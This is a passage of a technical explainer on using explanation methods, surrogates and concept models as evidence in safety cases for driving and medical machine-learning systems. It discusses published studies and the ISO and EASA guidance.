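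The engineer can now check whether this result still holds in a new environment. Suppose the detector misses 40 of 500 signs (8%) at 20 metres in heavy rain. This is above the 3% limit, so the earlier result does not apply there. The new data give a range of about 5.6% to 10.4%, which raises the upper limit on the probability of running the sign to 31 in 10,000, even if rain has no effect at the other distances. Because the data come from real images, they include skid marks and anything else present in the test drives. However, the result is a probability for conditions like those of the drives, not a proof for every image. Multiplying the miss rates also assumes that a miss at 40 metres does not make a miss at 20 metres more likely. A sticker on the sign could cause all three misses, so the model would need a separate situation for damaged signs.

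Engineers can also correct the estimates while the vehicle is driving, so that the controller never receives one that the proof excludes. The vehicle's recent position and its speed restrict where it can be now. Suppose the lane-keeping cart was between 0.2 and 0.4 metres left of the centre a tenth of a second ago. At 2.8 metres per second it can have moved at most 0.28 metres, so it must now be between 0.08 metres right and 0.68 metres left of the centre. If the network's estimate is 1.1 metres left, it is wrong, and the correction can replace it with a value from the possible range.

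The proof then has to cover the correction too. It must also allow for wrong estimates that look plausible, such as 0.6 metres when the true distance is 0.1, because the correction does not reject them. Each rejected estimate widens the possible range by 0.28 metres on both sides. After six rejections in a row, the range reaches 2.08 metres on the left, and the engineer can no longer show that the cart is in its lane. The cart has to stop or switch to another sensor before then, about half a second after the last accepted estimate.

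## Using explainer evidence in a safety case

A proof about a stand-in model, a rule from a surrogate and a concept score do not directly describe how the network behaves on the road. A safety case that uses any of them therefore needs a claim about the explainer, a claim about the network, and a claim that connects the two. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), each claim is a goal with its own evidence. The connecting claim is the easiest to leave out because the diagram looks complete without it.

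### A safety case for German traffic signs

Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, built a safety argument around a concept bottleneck model, which must decide from named concepts. Their example is a driving assistant for construction zones on motorways. It asks the driver to take over when it recognises a roadwork sign, so the dangerous error is missing one.

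The model sorts pictures of single signs into the 43 classes of a standard German data set. The researchers described these classes with 43 concepts in five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. For example, a roadwork sign is white and triangular, with a red border and a construction-site symbol. An image network predicts the concepts, the model rounds each prediction to yes or no, and a small second network chooses the class. The rounding prevents leakage through graded scores, but the researchers believe it also lowers accuracy.

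They trained this model and an ordinary network 50 times each. Recall here is the share of each class's signs that a model recognises, averaged over the classes.

| | Concept model | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, average run | 97.34% | 99.06% |
| Accuracy, best run | 98.15% | 99.55% |
| Recall, average run | 95.72% | 98.63% |
| Recall, best run | 97.56% | 99.29% |

On average, the concept model makes nearly three times as many mistakes as the ordinary network. Costa de Araujo and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could reduce the gap, since the best runs are closer together. But the accuracy gap only shrinks from 1.7 percentage points on average to 1.4 between the best runs, and the best concept model makes about four times as many mistakes as the best ordinary network. For roadwork signs, the concept model's average recall was about 2 points lower, and the best concept model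 missed one sign.

### What the concepts contribute to each goal

The safety case follows a general argument from *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, which splits the top goal into five. Costa de Araujo and colleagues list contributions to four of them:

| Goal | Contribution of the concept model |
|---|---|
| The specification is adequate | Each class has a description in concepts |
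| The design can meet the requirements | The middle layer is readable, and rules can restrict its output |
| Tests show that the model meets the requirements | Each concept gets its own requirement |
| The system detects and handles faults in operation | The rules also run as a check in the car |

The requirement "Roadwork signs shall be detected" becomes a minimum precision and recall for the class, plus a minimum recall for each of its four concepts. The researchers do not set these minimums. The minimum recall would have to be higher for each concept than for the class, because a model that finds each of the four concepts in 99% of roadwork signs may find all four in only 96%. The model receives pictures that already contain a sign, so showing that signs are detected requires further evidence from whatever component finds the sign in the camera frame.

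To check whether decisions agree with concepts, the researchers counted four outcomes on the test pictures:

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Class right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Class wrong | 0 | 285 |

They take the zero as a sign of coherence. It is good evidence about the step from concepts to class, but an engineer could get the same evidence by giving the second network the 43 correct combinations. For the 57 pictures in the top right, the model gave the correct answer with a partly false explanation. In one, it recognised the end of an 80 km/h limit but reported a red border that the sign does not have.

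The table doesn't show that the "triangular" score depends on the sign's shape. As in the bird data, all pictures of a class have the same concept labels, so the image network could recognise the class and infer the concepts from it. Costa de Araujo and colleagues list correlated concepts as a threat to their results and accept that the concept predictor is still a black box. A safety case would therefore also need tests with altered signs.

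They also propose measuring how severe a failure is by the *Hamming distance*, the number of wrong concepts in each picture. A warning about ice, which the model classified as "keep right", had seven wrong concepts. The missed roadwork sign had only one. The model missed the construction-site symbol and classified the sign as "yield", which has the same colour, border and shape in this vocabulary. The count is useful for finding pictures that confuse the image network, but it does not measure danger. To measure danger, an engineer would have to weight each confusion by what the car does next.

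The rules have a similar weakness. They require exactly one main colour and one shape, and allow at most one border colour, three numbers and three symbols. They catch a "priority road" sign in which the model found no concepts and which it classified as "no entry". But the concepts for the missed roadwork sign and the ice warning break none of the rules, because each set describes a possible sign. The paper does not report how many of the 285 errors the rules catch, and the goal about operation depends on that number.

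Traffic signs suit this approach because they share a few standard colours, shapes and symbols. Costa de Araujo and colleagues expect pedestrians to be much harder to describe.

### A ventilator model explained after training

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) kept an opaque network and explained it afterwards. The network uses 25 items from an intensive-care record to predict whether a patient on a ventilator will be ready to have the breathing tube removed in the next hour. Staff may have to reinsert the tube urgently if they remove it too early, but waiting too long puts the patient at risk of complications such as pneumonia.

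Jia and colleagues compared six types of model on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the model separates the two groups of patients perfectly. The network scored 0.923, and the best readable model, a logistic regression, scored 0.827. Rudin's rule would allow choosing the network, since no readable model in the comparison performed as well. Jia and colleagues then use explanations to support three goals in their safety case.

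To decide whether the training data should include patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours, the researchers trained one version of the network with these patients and one without. They took one patient for whom only the version trained without the group was right, and estimated which training cases had most harmed the other version's prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful cases came from the group, so the researchers left it out. A single patient is weak evidence for excluding the very people for whom removing the tube had gone wrong.

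To support the goal that the network relies on *clinically sensible factors*, they ranked its inputs with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity for a patient with its activity for a reference input and traces the difference back to individual inputs. Averaged over all patients, sedation level ranked highest, followed by oxygen setting and ventilator mode. Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. Clinicians found the ranking plausible, although an average near zero can hide a strong effect on a few patients.

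The last explanation supports *robustness*, meaning that small changes in the input do not reverse the prediction. For one patient, a program searched for altered records that would change the prediction from "continue ventilation" to "ready". The smallest alteration it found changed five items, and Jia and colleagues count this as robustness for that patient. However, the result proves only that five changes are enough. A robustness claim needs evidence that no smaller alteration would work, and the search may have missed one. Jia and colleagues do mark the goal as incomplete, because one patient cannot represent all patients.

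Their diagram pairs the ranking with a separate goal, that DeepLIFT was a reasonable method to choose, and supports this goal with a list of the method's general advantages. The diagram has no goal stating that the ranking is faithful to this particular network. The engineers could support such a goal by altering high-ranked and low-ranked items and comparing how much the prediction changes. The altered records need no faithfulness goal because the network itself produced the new predictions.

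Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable but cannot assure safety by themselves. An explanation describes what a model does, and clinicians still have to judge whether that is acceptable. The safety case leaves its goals for data quality and software correctness undeveloped. The researchers list code analysis, test coverage, formal verification and clinical trials as further sources of evidence. They also note that engineers must regenerate the explanations whenever the model changes.

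### An argument fragment for a surrogate

The following invented fragment of a safety case uses a surrogate, which neither of these safety cases does. A network uses camera images to brake a car behind a stopped vehicle. An engineer has fitted a tree with a single split to the network's output. The tree predicts braking at 5 m/s² if the gap is more than 7 metres, and at 6 m/s² otherwise. As in the earlier braking proof, the car starts 9 to 10 metres away at 8 m/s, with a braking decision every half second.

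| Subject | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Network | In at least 99.9% of daylight approaches, the car stops without touching the vehicle | The three claims below |
| Surrogate | If the tree does the braking, the car always stops at least 1 metre short | Calculation for the whole range of starting distances |
| Fidelity | In at least 99.9% of daylight approaches, the network never brakes more than 0.5 m/s² less than the tree | No exception in 2,995 independent approaches (95% confidence) |
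| Car | The car slows down as the calculation assumes | Brake tests |

When the tree controls the car from a starting gap of 9 metres, the gap shrinks to 5, then 2.25, then 1 metre, where the car stops. As in the earlier proof, braking 0.5 m/s² less at every step leaves a gap of half a metre, and braking 1 m/s² less causes a collision. The safety margin therefore determines how much disagreement is acceptable, and a general standard such as "98% fidelity" could not replace this calculation.

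With the surrogate tree in this fragment, nobody has to trust the network to brake behind a real vehicle 2,995 times. The engineers can record the approaches with a human driving and run the network on the frames afterwards. If the network had done the braking, the successful stops would support the top claim directly, and the argument would not need the tree.

A reviewer should still raise several doubts:

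- A car's nose dips under hard braking, which changes the camera's view. Frames from a gentle human driver may not show how the network brakes when it is in control.
- The recorded frames have to cover the gaps and speeds that the network's own braking would produce, including those closest to a collision.
- If all the stopped vehicles had their brake lights on, the network may be responding to the lights. The tree would match it on every recording and fail to predict what happens behind a parked car.
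- The engineers may have used some of the 2,995 approaches to fit the tree or to choose the limit of 0.5 m/s².
- The fidelity evidence expires when somebody retrains the network or replaces the camera, but the calculation for the tree remains valid.
- One approach in 1,000 may still fall outside the argument, and the hazard analysis has to show that this is acceptable.

The fragment supports a claim about how hard the network brakes, but not the claim that it brakes because the gap is short, since the network may be responding to brake lights.

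### What the rules require in late 2026

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Under the requirements that Hawkins reproduces from it, verification must provide both evidence that the system meets its safety requirements and "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". The reproduced requirements do not mention explainers, surrogates or a level of fidelity, but an explainer could contribute to that confidence, for instance by helping testers find out whether a sign detector relies on the background.

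Hawkins's worked safety case for the stop-sign detector uses no explainer. It relies on data checks, a performance test and robustness tests, and people outside the development team create the final test images. It still needs its own connecting claim because it combines the limits on missed signs, false detections and position errors into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Engineers must justify that a detector with this score also meets the original limits.

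The stated scope of ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 is to describe explanation methods for AI in general and to give guidance on which of them suit the objectives of different groups, such as developers, policymakers and users. That can help an engineer choose a method, but the scope does not include setting acceptance levels for safety evidence.

Aviation has more detailed objectives. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets them out in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance and not yet a binding rule. Its 19 explainability objectives cover four areas:

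- **Development and investigation (EXP-01 to EXP-03).** The applicant identifies who needs explanations, apart from the end users, and documents the methods that meet those needs. The explanations should at least help to link inputs to outputs, detect remaining bias and show the absence of unintended behaviour.
- **Monitoring and recording (EXP-04 to EXP-09).** The system indicates its confidence and checks that inputs and outputs stay within their limits. It also needs a way to record enough data for investigators to reconstruct an accident.
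- **Explanations for pilots, controllers and other end users (EXP-10 to EXP-17).** These must be clear, relevant, timely and valid, with a suitable level of detail.
- **Responses to warnings (EXP-18 and EXP-19).** End users receive procedures for handling the monitors' outputs, and information about unsafe operating conditions.

EASA lists "local approximation", the family to which LIME belongs, among its examples of methods for explaining a single output. None of the 19 objectives sets a minimum fidelity. EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that explanations are valid, but EASA suggests no means of compliance for it, though it does for most of the objectives around it.

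The same paper also covers "surrogate modelling", but uses the term for a machine-learning model that replaces a slow physics simulation, for example of an aircraft structure. The applicant must record the accuracy and fidelity of the original simulation, and identify and reduce the extra uncertainty from the surrogate. The surrogate's accuracy should match the simulation's credibility, or the applicant must compensate for the difference. These would be sensible demands on an explainer too, but EASA does not apply them to explainers, and they include no numerical threshold.

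EASA is now turning this guidance into regulation. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on the second issue of the concept paper. EASA published the first proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the framework's elements.

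Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* describes the proposal as the first of two stages. The second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation rules, but there was no public sign of it by early December 2026. EASA also invited comments on a third issue of the concept paper until 12 August 2026. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of the work running until 2027. Applicants therefore have to justify their own fidelity limits and, when EASA adopts the specifications, check those limits against them.

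In a 2026 paper presenting its approach to the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA gives a principle that is useful here. It applies to AI-based tools that approved organisations use in their work. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

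The same principle would make sense for explainers. If testers use a failure rule to find a weakness and confirm it on the detector, the safety case can cite their test and needs little evidence about where the rule came from. But the argument relies on the braking tree itself, so the tree's fidelity needs evidence as strong as the claim it supports.

### Should a safety case have to include explanations?

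The argument for requiring explanations is that experts can use them to spot shortcuts that tests miss, by applying knowledge that isn't in the written requirements. If ethnicity had come first in the ranking for the ventilator model, the clinicians would have objected, even with the same test score. Explanations can also make faults easier to repair. With the explanation for the missed roadwork sign, engineers know to check how the model recognises the construction-site symbol, while an ordinary classifier would have given them only the wrong class.

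People who would rely on testing and monitoring alone can reply that these methods measure the network that will actually drive the car. An explanation can be wrong and still convince an expert, especially if it matches what the expert expected. Building explanations into the model can also make it less safe. If adding a readable layer makes a construction-zone assistant miss 2% more roadwork signs, it will miss handovers as a result. EASA treats evidence of performance as a precondition and considers explainability "impractical" without it.

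But testing and monitoring also have gaps, such as failures in familiar scenes and conditions too rare for the test set, so many projects combine the approaches. SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center from 2022 to 2025, worked on cars, trains and spacecraft. It adapted the usual safety development process to deep learning and designed architectures in which other components supervise the network while it runs. Demonstrators from such projects can show that the parts work together. Researchers would also have to count the faults that explanations reveal and ordinary tests miss to find out whether the explanations add safety.

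Requiring evidence that fits each claim would be more useful than requiring an explanation in every safety case. A poor explanation could easily satisfy the second rule, since neither the requirements that Hawkins reproduces nor EASA's 19 objectives set a fidelity limit. For example, a direct test on representative frames is better evidence than any surrogate that a detector finds 95% of stop signs. To show that the detector does not depend on the background, engineers need an experiment that changes the background and keeps the sign the same.
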